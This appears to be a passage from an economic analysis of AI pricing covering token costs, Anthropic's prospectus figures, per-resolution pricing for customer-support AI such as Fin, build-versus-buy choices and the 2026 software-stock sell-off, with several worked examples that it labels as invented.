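Suppose a developer charges $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output or reasoning (invented prices). To answer the email about a late parcel, the model reads 8,000 tokens of the retailer's policies, which are the same for every email, and 2,000 tokens of messages and order records. It then writes a 300-token reply.

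| How the retailer runs the model | Cost per email |
|---|---|
| No caching | $0.0230 |
| Policies cached | $0.0086 |
| Policies cached, half price for replies that can wait overnight | $0.0043 |
| No caching, 1,500 tokens of reasoning before the reply | $0.0380 |

The most expensive of these costs nearly nine times as much as the cheapest, although the model and the email are the same.

The Main Thread describes such price lists as textbook monopoly behaviour, in which a seller charges more to buyers who are willing to pay more. Costs explain part of the pattern just as well, because caching saves the seller work and "batch" jobs, which can wait, can run on machines that would otherwise be idle. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers off-peak discounts, the only time-of-day pricing that Gupta found. The monopoly explanation fits model tiers better, because a developer can charge demanding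 customers far more for its best model than the model costs to run.

Gupta compared the payment terms of eight companies that sell models or inference to other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic required customers to buy credits in advance, while the other six billed them afterwards. Five of the eight also charged by machine time or by the second of output, so some model output has no token price.

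Developers can also sell tokens in bundles. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* argues that a seller doesn't need to know what each customer does with a model, because the customer's total demand for computing is a good enough summary of those uses. The seller can offer several token budgets, and each customer's choice shows how much they expect to use.

### When a dearer token gives a cheaper task

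In another invented example, a company can use either of two models to fix bugs in its software. The last row is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, as before.

| | Cheap tokens | Dear tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $0.50 | $3 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2 | $15 |
| Tokens read per attempt | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Tokens written per attempt | 200,000 | 40,000 |
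| Cost of an attempt | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| Success rate | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per completed repair | $6.00 | $3.33 |

The second model's tokens cost at least six times as much as the first's, but it uses a fifth as many and succeeds more than twice as often. It costs less per repair as long as its success rate stays above 50%.

The ranking reverses for a simple job. If both models read 2,000 tokens and write 2,000 to translate a page, and both nearly always get it right, the page costs half a cent with the first model and 3.6 cents with the second. A buyer therefore has to try both on its own work to find out which is cheaper. The same page can also contain more tokens for one model than for another, because developers split text in different ways.

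### Prices at constant capability

Researchers have to compare models of similar quality to find out whether model output has become cheaper. Demirer and colleagues measure quality with an index that combines eight benchmark tests, on a scale that can be read as 0 to 100. They take most of their prices and usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. They also have company-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and another works partly for Amazon. Both companies sell model output.

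The price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. At a steady rate, it would have halved roughly every two and a half months. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also report a thousandfold fall in the journal version.

This is the price of reaching a test score, which isn't quite the price of a piece of work. The calculation uses the price of an input token and ignores how many tokens a model needs. If input and output prices have both fallen a thousandfold, but a small new model must write ten times as much to match GPT-4, the cost of the output has fallen only a hundredfold. Buyers also don't seem to treat models with the same score as interchangeable. Open models, which anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December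 2025. The score alone explains about a tenth of the variation in prices between models.

The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly fell in 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. The median model score, weighted by tokens used, rose from 30 to 44, so customers benefited mainly through better output at the same price. A statistician could therefore report a collapse in prices or no change, depending on whether the deflator adjusted for quality.

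Developers of closed models rarely change the price of an existing model. Closed models' prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by usage, compared with 10.5% for open models. Price cuts usually come through new models that do more for the same price or the same for less. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%.

Sellers of open models compete more directly, because any company with enough computing power can sell the same model. In late 2025, at least ten companies sold each of 14 open models, but their prices for the same model still differed widely. Faster service explains some of the difference, but a buyer who never compares sellers may well be overpaying.

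### Market shares and switching

No developer kept the lead on OpenRouter for long. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took much of both companies' business after releasing a cheap coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February.

Much of this turnover was between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of the main rival models fell little. The release of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't noticeably reduce usage of any other leading model, so it seems to have attracted new work. These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a release and can't rule out other causes, such as a large customer joining the marketplace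 that week.

Companies on Azure seemed to stick more to one model. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still gave over 90% of their usage to one model. Azure offered few widely used models besides OpenAI's in that period, so its records can't show how readily customers would switch developers.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how often customers switch models, since the service exists to make switching easy. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the inference market at just under 1%. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent usage, and its customers are disproportionately startups. A bank that has spent months testing one model on its own documents has more to lose by switching.

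Not all customers want the best model. On OpenRouter, the average score of the models used was 51 for programming and 32 for translation. Nine-tenths of tokens came from models scoring about 60 or less, although the best available model scored over 70. A developer whose model is no longer the best can therefore keep customers whose work doesn't require the best.

### Why spending rises while prices fall

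If a price p leads buyers to use a quantity D(p), they spend p × D(p). The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price falls by 1%. For a small change in price,

change in spending = D(p) × (1 − ε) × change in price

When ε is above 1, the bracket is negative, so a price cut raises spending. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The table shows what happens when the price halves and ε stays constant.

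| Elasticity | Quantity used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1.0 | +100% | no change |
| 1.11 | +116% | +8% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate of how strongly usage responds to price is 1.11. They compared companies selling the same open model on the same day and measured how usage shifted when one changed its price. A simpler comparison that ignored differences in quality gave a lower estimate of 0.55, because better models cost more and attract more use.

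Even 1.11 is probably too high for the market as a whole. When one seller cuts its price, part of its extra usage comes from other sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so the estimate partly measures its software's response to price. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true figure could be below 1. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox has limited scope in the short run, but daily data wouldn't capture added usage from companies that need a year to reorganise their work around cheap AI.

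Spending has nevertheless grown fast. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. A wider measure from the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional bank of the US central bank, has grown more slowly. American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI of all kinds in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026.

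The retailer's bill shows how this can happen. The figures, all invented, start at 10,000 emails a month, 2,000 tokens per email and a single price of $10 per million tokens.

| What changes | Tokens a month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 million | $200 |
| The price falls to $1 per million | 20 million | $20 |
| The AI also reads each customer's history and checks its reply, using 20,000 tokens per email | 200 million | $200 |
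| The retailer adds a new task, summarising 50,000 product reviews at 1,000 tokens each | 250 million | $250 |
| It moves the emails to a better model at $3 per million | 250 million | $650 |

At the old price, summarising each review would have cost one cent. If a summary is worth half a cent to the retailer, the task becomes worthwhile only after the price falls below that. The move to a better model, by contrast, depends on what the new model can do as well as on its price. Economists would call this a shift in demand, which an elasticity estimated from small daily price changes doesn't capture.

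There is some evidence for each of these steps. The rise in the median score on OpenRouter shows buyers moving to better models, and the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash suggests that buyers may use a cheap model for new tasks. OpenAI also found heavier use among existing customers, with firms already subscribing to ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 generating about four times as many output tokens by March 2026 (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). That growth combines longer tasks, additional tasks and more employees using the product.

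Anthropic's results allow a rough comparison of price and volume. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million over the same period. Without these reductions, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion, or 52%. They lowered the average price by only about 3%, which can't plausibly have caused a 52% rise in use. Most of the growth must have come from new customers, new tasks and heavier use that would have happened anyway.

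Token counts are a poor substitute for sales figures because usage can grow faster than revenue. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026 while its value at published prices rose by only about 15%. The average list price per token therefore fell by roughly 40% in a month, probably because customers used cheaper models for more of their work. These figures cover only one month on one platform.

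### Anthropic's accounts

The most detailed public accounts of a company that mainly sells model output come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public. American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus. An amendment on 2 November added unaudited third-quarter figures.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times the figure for the same period of 2025. About 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

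The prospectus reports a measure that Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by spending on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had $2.08, from revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to Sacra, when revenue was $17.0 billion and computing cost $9.9 billion. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) expresses the same result as computing costs equal to 58% of revenue.

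Anthropic's ratio of 2.08 leaves 52% of revenue after computing costs. That isn't a gross margin, because the ratio includes the computing used to train and test future models, which is most of the computing, but excludes any delivery costs other than computing.

Anthropic's gross margin is about 85%. Kahn reports that its cost of revenue, which covers the tokens served to customers, was $2.4 billion in the first half, or 15% of revenue. Sacra's figures imply that all computing cost about $8.9 billion in the same six months. If the whole $2.4 billion was computing, about $6.5 billion went to other computing, mostly for research and training. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, but that exceeds Sacra's implied total for all computing, so it probably includes other research expenses.

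| First half of 2026 | Costs deducted from revenue | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Serving customers | 85% |
| Revenue after computing | All computing, including training | 45% |
| Adjusted operating margin | All operating costs except pay in shares and some non-cash charges | 10% |
| Operating margin | All operating costs | −4% |

The net loss was far larger, at about $80 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

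Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) used data on computing to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. That is much closer to the share of revenue Anthropic had left after paying for all its computing than to its margin on serving customers. Such estimates can be badly wrong if they can't separate the computing used to serve customers from the rest.

Even the 85% gross margin leaves out marketplace fees, which some companies might deduct. Peterson reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the fee as an operating expense. If the fees took the same share of revenue in 2026 as in 2025, counting them as a cost of revenue would lower the gross margin to about 78%.

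The 85% margin shows how much Anthropic earns from serving one more request with a model it already has. It is a weaker measure of the whole business, because customers move to newer models within months and Anthropic has to keep training them to keep its prices up. This makes training closer to a regular running cost than to a one-time investment. But training costs don't rise with each new customer, so a growing developer can spread them over more sales.

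### Fixed commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic's critics and admirers mostly agree on these figures but disagree about how long the revenue will last. The prospectus listed seven infrastructure contracts worth about $630 billion. According to Tully, 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the machines.

A week later, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reported a higher total of $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. This total includes contracts signed after September, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. It excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

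The burden depends on when the payments fall due, which Rijo describes as over two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, $895 billion is about $45 billion a year, not much more than the $39 billion annual rate of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter. If most of it is due in the first ten years, the annual cost could approach $90 billion. Anthropic would then need about $154 billion a year in revenue to keep its ratio of revenue to computing costs at 1.72, more than twice its third-quarter rate of revenue.

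Customers have promised far less in return. Many contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that at the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than its revenue for a single quarter. The company has been offering discounts to large customers that agree to spend a minimum amount for several years.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the favourable view. He points out that the company brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half, that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, and that its huge net loss is an accounting effect. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That is strong evidence of demand, but nearly every customer was expanding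 its use of AI that year, so the figure can't show what they would do if a rival offered the same quality for less. Mowshowitz links the slower growth in the third quarter to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's.

The third quarter also shows why a developer might sign long contracts for computing. Anthropic attributed its operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. If long contracts had made that computing 30% cheaper (an invented figure), the ratio would have been 2.03 instead of 1.72. Long contracts help a developer avoid paying more for computing or turning customers away, but they carry the risk that demand will be lower than expected.

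Peterson calculates how much revenue Anthropic would need to justify its May valuation of $965 billion. If investors require a 15% annual return and the company eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as free cash, it would need annual sales of about $1.47 trillion in ten years. With a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, it would need $386 billion. About three-quarters of the value in the first case comes from cash earned after the tenth year, so that case depends on Anthropic keeping a strong position in a market where the leading models have so far changed every few months. Peterson also considers other income that developers might add, including payment for finished work.

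A price war would hurt Anthropic more than a loss of customers on the same scale. If prices had been 30% lower in the third quarter and usage unchanged, revenue would have fallen to $11.9 billion, or 1.20 times the $9.9 billion cost of computing. If usage had been 30% lower instead, revenue would have fallen by the same amount, but Anthropic could have saved some of the computing cost. Lower prices would attract more usage, but with a price elasticity near 1, revenue would be about the same as before the cut and Anthropic would have more requests to serve.

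Based on the first-half figures, Anthropic could cut its prices by about 45% and still cover its computing costs, assuming usage stayed the same. It could cut them by about 85% before it lost money on serving customers. With a cut between 45% and 85%, it would profit from serving its existing models but could not pay for all the computing needed to develop the next ones. Non-cancellable contracts make such deep cuts more likely, because a developer that has already committed to paying for its machines gains from selling their output cheaply when they would otherwise sit idle.

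## Who keeps the gain when AI work becomes cheap

When a model developer cuts its prices, a vendor that charges per resolution keeps the whole saving until its contracts come up for renewal. Customers can then ask for a lower price, and the size of the reduction depends on each side's alternatives to signing.

### The bargaining range

The lowest price a seller can accept for long is what the task costs it. The highest price a buyer will pay is the cost of its best alternative, which may be an employee, a rival vendor or a system it builds itself. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal.

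Suppose an employee costs the retailer $6 per resolved email, and a vendor spends $0.33 per paid resolution and charges $0.99. The gain is the $5.67 difference between the two costs. The retailer keeps $5.01 of it (88%) and the vendor keeps $0.66 (12%).

If f is the floor, v the ceiling and b the seller's share of the gap, the price is

p = f + b(v − f)

If the vendor's cost halves to $0.165 and the two sides renegotiate, splitting the gap as before, the price falls to about $0.84. The retailer gets nearly 15 of the 16.5 cents saved, because it was already getting 88% of the gain.

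The $6 ceiling is a high estimate. A salaried employee costs the same even with fewer emails to answer, so the retailer saves $6 only if it cuts hours, avoids hiring or has other useful work for that employee. In some billed resolutions, the customer also simply gave up. If only 530 of 650 are real, as in the earlier example, a billed resolution is worth $4.89 on average.

A second vendor changes the price far more than either of these corrections do. Suppose it uses the same model, has the same costs and resolves the same 6,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails. The retailer's best alternative is now to buy from the rival. If one vendor asks $0.99, the other can offer $0.90 and still make money, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $0.33. The retailer then keeps nearly all of the $5.67, and nearly all of the savings from any later fall in costs. In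 practice the price must stay somewhat above $0.33, since vendors also pay for research and sales.

| The retailer's best alternative | Highest price it would pay |
|---|---|
| An employee at $6 per email | $6.00 |
| An equally good rival charging $0.33 | $0.33 |
| The same rival, if switching costs $12,000 | $0.50 |
| The same rival, if it resolves 60% of emails and the present vendor 67% | $0.92 |

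The third row spreads the $12,000 over a year's 72,000 resolutions, which adds $0.17 to each. In the last row, the better vendor resolves 700 more emails a month, which saves $4,200 of employees' time. The retailer would therefore pay that vendor up to $6,180 a month for 6,700 resolutions, compared with $1,980 for the rival's 6,000.

A vendor with a lead of seven percentage points can thus charge nearly three times its rival's price. Each email the AI fails to resolve costs the retailer $6, so buyers have good reason to pay more for slightly better quality if they can measure the difference.

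### Will the price of an outcome hold?

Sierra expects the cost of "raw intelligence" to fall and bring down the price of any software billed by the computing it uses. But it argues that an outcome, such as a processed insurance claim or a customer who decides to stay, is worth the same to the buyer whatever the model costs.

The value of an outcome sets the ceiling on its price only when the buyer has no cheaper way to get the same result. If two vendors will resolve an email for $0.40, no retailer will pay $6, even though the resolution is as useful as before. Sierra's argument therefore holds for outcomes that few companies can deliver, and it weakens as more companies learn to deliver them.

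Fin's price is the best evidence for Sierra's side. It has stayed at $0.99 since March 2023, while the price of model output of a given quality has fallen sharply. But Fin resolved 23% of conversations at launch, and Salesforce (2026), its new owner, now puts the average at 76%. The additional resolutions probably include harder questions that employees used to handle, so $0.99 now buys more difficult work on average, and the price adjusted for difficulty has fallen.

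HubSpot's change from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolution suggests the opposite. Published prices for a support resolution now range from HubSpot's $0.50 to Salesforce's $2 for Help Agent. This fourfold spread suggests that buyers don't yet treat these products as interchangeable, although vendors define a resolution differently and large customers may negotiate discounts. Sierra doesn't publish its rates, so outsiders can't check whether its prices have held.

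### What stops a rival from matching the offer

Integration has long protected software companies from competitors because customers that have connected one product to their order records and mailbox are reluctant to repeat the work for another. Klein and Wieczorek (2026) argue in *The Headless Firm* that AI agents could remove much of this protection. Connecting 20 systems directly to one another means maintaining 190 links, but a common protocol reduces that to 20, and agents can write and repair many of those. Companies could then buy each task from whichever specialist does it best.

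In the table above, this would move the retailer from the third row to the second. Klein and Wieczorek say this would happen only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it, and if companies can fairly easily leave their "system of record", the main database of their customers, orders or staff. Their paper is a theoretical model, and both are founders of Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of market.

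Private data may protect a vendor for longer. A vendor with millions of past support conversations can train and test its AI on them, which a new rival can't do. The advantage is smaller if the customer owns the transcripts and can give them to another vendor.

Reputation matters because quality is hard for buyers to check. A false answer about a parcel looks like a good one in the transcript, so a retailer may reasonably pay more to a vendor with a long record than to an unknown one with the same test scores. The unknown vendor can try to compensate by offering a guarantee, as Cognition has done for its coding agent, but the guarantee protects the buyer only if the vendor has the money to honor it.

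A seller can also charge for bearing risk. Suppose one task in 100 goes wrong and costs $20 to fix. A seller that guarantees to cover this cost needs an extra $0.20 per task to break even. It profits from the guarantee only if it makes fewer errors than its rivals, or if buyers will pay more than $0.20 to avoid the uncertainty.

### Model developers as competitors

OpenAI has offered to let some major customers pay only for completed tasks, which puts it in competition with companies that buy its models. Model developers have a cost advantage over those companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents serving customers for each dollar of revenue.

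Suppose an application company spends $0.20 on each attempt, of which $0.15 goes to the model developer for tokens. If serving those tokens costs the developer 15% of their price, the developer could make the same attempt for about $0.07. At a 60% success rate, each resolution would cost the developer $0.12, compared with $0.33 for the application company. The developer could therefore make a profit charging $0.30 per resolution, while the application company would lose money at that price.

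The developer has this advantage only while it has spare computing capacity. If it is turning buyers away, each attempt it makes for itself uses tokens it could have sold for $0.15, so its true cost is the same as the application company's. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter, which suggests it had little to spare. A developer also has to connect the AI to each customer's systems and test it there. The application companies it undercuts can also switch to another developer.

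Dong's account of the OpenAI deals includes no sales or success rates, so it is evidence that developers want this business but not that they are good at it.

### What Fin gains from its own model

An application company that trains its own model depends less on a supplier that may become a rival. It can also widen the range of prices that both it and its customers would accept. By Intercom's own measurements, Fin's model Apex is much cheaper to run than the leading general models, which reduces the lowest price Intercom can accept. Apex also resolves two percentage points more conversations than GPT-5.4 by those measurements, which increases the most a customer would pay.

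The small difference in success rates saves the retailer 200 contacts with an employee on 10,000 emails, worth $1,200. If a rival using GPT-5.4 charged $0.33 per resolution, the retailer would pay up to $0.49 for Apex. The better success rate would therefore be worth about $0.16 per resolution to Fin, not much less than the $0.23 saving in Apex's running costs in the earlier example.

Fin held its price at $0.99, so it kept the savings from lower running costs. Customers gained too, because the AI left their employees fewer conversations to handle. It is uncertain how long Fin can keep its share of the gain, since the next general model could easily close a two-point gap. A buyer should compare the models on its own conversations before paying for the difference.

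### Salesforce buys Fin

Salesforce agreed on 15 June 2026 to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It expected to complete the purchase in the fiscal quarter that began in November, but did so early, on 10 September. Fin is now part of Salesforce's AI Labs, where it is meant to keep developing its own models and serving its existing customers.

Salesforce paid about $120,000 for each of Fin's roughly 30,000 customers. At $0.99 each, the roughly 2 million resolutions a week mentioned earlier would bring in about $103 million a year, or one thirty-fifth of the purchase price. That figure excludes revenue from Fin's help-desk software. Still, Salesforce was clearly paying for profits it expects in future, so Fin's former shareholders have already received part of the gain from cheap AI work.

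The purchase also means that one company now sells resolutions at both $0.99 and $2. A retailer that could previously use Fin's price to bargain with Salesforce now has to seek a competing offer from Zendesk, Atlassian, Decagon or Sierra, which is still a fair number of alternatives. Whether either price changes over the next year will help show how much Fin was restraining Salesforce's pricing.

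Salesforce has kept buying companies. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) lists agreements to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which also automates customer service, and about $5.6 billion for Braze, which makes marketing software. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) relays a report of talks to buy Listen Labs, whose AI interviews a client's customers and writes up the results. The $2 billion price under discussion was 67 times revenue, which implies sales of about $30 million a year, and the talks could still have failed. At such prices, a challenger's owners may do better by selling the company than by winning the market.

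### Charging AI for access to the records

Salesforce can also earn from AI that it doesn't own. In August it launched Claudeforce, which lets people use Anthropic's Claude to carry out tasks in Salesforce without opening the program. According to Dong, customers must upgrade to a more expensive subscription to use it, and Salesforce plans to benefit whenever an outside AI uses data held in its applications. On 2 December Salesforce added a similar connection for ChatGPT, and Wheatley notes that one for Microsoft's Copilot already exists.

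Suppose an outside vendor's AI has to look up three records to answer an email, and the owner of the records charges a hypothetical $0.05 for each. The vendor's cost per attempt rises from $0.20 to $0.35, and its cost per resolution from $0.33 to $0.58. The record owner's own AI doesn't pay the fee, so the owner can charge $0.50 per resolution, a price the outside vendor can't match without losing money.

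The cost of moving the records elsewhere limits the fee. A company with 15 years of sales history in Salesforce, and hundreds of employees trained to use it, will tolerate a high fee before it leaves. Klein and Wieczorek identify such gatekeeping as a way for large firms to regain control of a market that common protocols had opened.

### Customers who build their own

The last alternative in the buyer's range is to do without a vendor. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the comparison for software in general. If monthly costs are constant, their two totals over T months are

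buying = Tp + I + A + S

building = B + V + M + T(h + m) + λF

A customer who buys software pays a monthly price, plus the costs of integration, administration and being locked in. Building it instead means paying to write the software, verify that it works and move to it, then paying for hosting and maintenance each month and bearing the expected cost of failures. The customer should build if that total is lower, after allowing for things like convenience and trust that are hard to price.

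Suppose a support AI costs the retailer $40,000 to write and test, $36,000 a year to maintain, and $0.33 per resolution to run (all figures invented). Ignoring the other terms, building it costs less over one year than paying a vendor $0.99 per resolution only above about 9,600 resolutions a month. The retailer has 6,000 a month, so it should buy. A company with 60,000 a month could build for $0.44 per resolution, so a vendor would have to charge close to that to keep it as a customer, and the company would get the lower price without having to build anything.

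If coding agents halved the $76,000 fixed cost, the break-even point would fall to about 4,800 resolutions a month and the retailer would save about $790 a month by building its own system. But if that system resolved 58% of emails instead of the vendor's 60%, employees would have to handle another 200 emails, which would take $1,200 of their time and eliminate the saving.

Malo and colleagues collected evidence on whether customers are building software instead of buying it. The most direct evidence comes from a McKinsey survey that gathered 1,719 responses in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software product or feature because it could build the functionality with coding agents. That is a large share, but it counts a rejected add-on the same as a rejected system. The survey also didn't establish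 how much money was involved or whether the homemade versions are still in use.

Programmers who build software for their own employers describe more modest aims. In the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 77.3% of the 13,338 who answered the relevant question said they were building small scripts, and 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor.

National spending data show no move away from vendors either. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of American businesses' software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The in-house figure may miss the effect of coding agents, because statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so its measured value doesn't change if the same developers produce twice as much for the same pay.

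The researchers also counted installations through Homebrew, a tool used mostly by programmers to install software on Macs. Yearly installations of Postman, a commercial product for testing connections between programs, more than doubled between 2019 and 2026 to 139,258. Those of Bruno, a free alternative, rose from almost none to 75,820. So a free rival can win many users while installations of the paid product keep growing, although these counts don't measure how many users pay.

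A project called Craft shows that writing an application's code can fall far short of replacing an existing product. In 12 days, its contributors used coding agents to produce 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. By the project's own assessment, the typical application was half ready for real work. A company that adopted one would still have to pay for most of the terms that follow B in the formula.

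Malo and colleagues propose checking in 2028 whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid vendors has risen above 18.6%. Companies will probably replace narrow tools such as screen recorders first, because one department can specify what it needs and see whether the result works.

### Service firms that adopt AI

Outsourcing companies, accountants and law firms can use the same models as the startups that hope to replace them. The established firms already have the customers, and they base their prices on human work.

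Suppose a call centre charges a retailer $5 per email and spends $4 on staff time for each. It installs an AI that costs $0.20 per attempt and resolves 60% of emails, and its staff handle the rest. The average cost falls to $1.80 and the profit per email rises from $1.00 to $3.20. On 100,000 emails a year, that is an extra $220,000 in profit.

The extra profit is safest until the contract ends. At renewal, another call centre with the same AI can make a profit at any price above $1.80, and if the price settles at $2.80, the profit returns to $1.00 per email. If the contract had two years left when the firm automated, the firm would have earned an extra $440,000 by renewal, less the cost of installing the AI.

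The same calculation applies to investors who buy service firms to automate them. The purchase makes sense if the contracts are long, customers rarely compare prices, or the buyer can automate better than other firms. The previous owners can do this calculation too, and they will ask for part of the gain in the sale price. Firms bought this way are usually private and seldom publish accounts, so outsiders can rarely check whether margins rose or stayed higher after contracts were renewed.

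Results from two public companies give a partial view of demand for human services. Malo and colleagues report that Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, had 21.9% fewer active buyers in its latest quarter than a year earlier, and 15.5% less marketplace revenue. Its management partly blamed AI. Upwork's adjusted profit rose by 12.3%, even though its active clients fell by 4.1% and the value of work sold fell by 3.6%. These results are weak evidence about firms with long contracts and trained staff.

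### Are software companies being displaced?

Early in 2026, investors sold software shares heavily because they feared that AI agents would reduce the need for seats and that customers would write their own programs. The press called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS). Sierra cites the fall as proof that the market has understood where software is going. Between December 2024 and May 2026, a fund of cloud-software shares lost about 15%, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained about 30%.

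Sierra's comparison ends soon after software shares' low point. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), an index of American software shares fell by more than 26% between late January and April. Another Chinese site, TMTPost (2026), reports a fall of 23.8% by 10 April for 153 listed business-software companies. That figure counts each company equally, so the losses were not limited to a few very large companies. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports that American software shares were at their highest of the year by October. Salesforce rose by about 23% in the days after its August results.

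A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can change a lot without any customer leaving. In the simplest valuation formula, a share whose annual payout starts at D and grows forever at a rate g is worth D/(r − g) if investors require a return r. If D is $1, r is 10% and g is 6%, the share is worth $25. If investors lower their forecast of g to 5%, its value falls 20% to $20, even though the starting payout is the same. Raising r to 11% with g still at 6% would have the same effect, and r can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

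The 2026 sell-off and rebound show that investors became more pessimistic about software, then less so. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, calls the episode "a misguided panic". Selland (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong*, thinks investors were right about the direction but early, and picked the wrong companies. An index can also recover while many of its members don't. Huxiu notes that some cybersecurity companies more than doubled in value over the year, and AI exposes their customers to more attacks.

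Renewals and seat counts would be much better evidence of whether customers are replacing software. If they are, they should renew fewer contracts or buy fewer seats, and this should happen first where AI does most of the users' work. Benioff called Salesforce's seats "durable", according to Wheatley, but the company's published figures for the quarter ending 31 October cover revenue and contracts, not seats, so they don't show whether customers are buying fewer.

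Salesforce's quarterly revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) attributes $470 million of that to Informatica, a data-management company Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, growth was about 8%. A software company can grow 8% by selling 8% more seats at the same price, or by raising prices 10% and losing 2% of its seats. Both companies would report the same revenue growth, but the first would be healthy while the second might be starting to decline.

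East Money (2026), a financial site, cites Salesforce's filing on revenue that customers have committed to but Salesforce has not yet recorded. The total was $65.3 billion, up 10%, and the part due within 12 months was $33.6 billion, up 14%. By subtraction, the part due later grew by only about 5% to 7%. This seems inconsistent with Benioff's statement that customers are signing longer contracts, which should make the later part grow faster. The timing of renewals could explain it, since a three-year contract in its last year adds nothing to the later part until the customer signs again.

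The figures rule out a collapse at Salesforce but not a slow loss of seats. The company's shares fell by more than 10% after it published them, mainly because it forecast growth of 8% to 10% for the next quarter, less than analysts had hoped for. In the quarter to April, Salesforce put annualized revenue from Agentforce, its AI product, at $1.2 billion, three times the level of a year earlier but under 3% of the total revenue it expects this year. If Salesforce began losing many seats to AI, Agentforce could not yet make up for the lost revenue.

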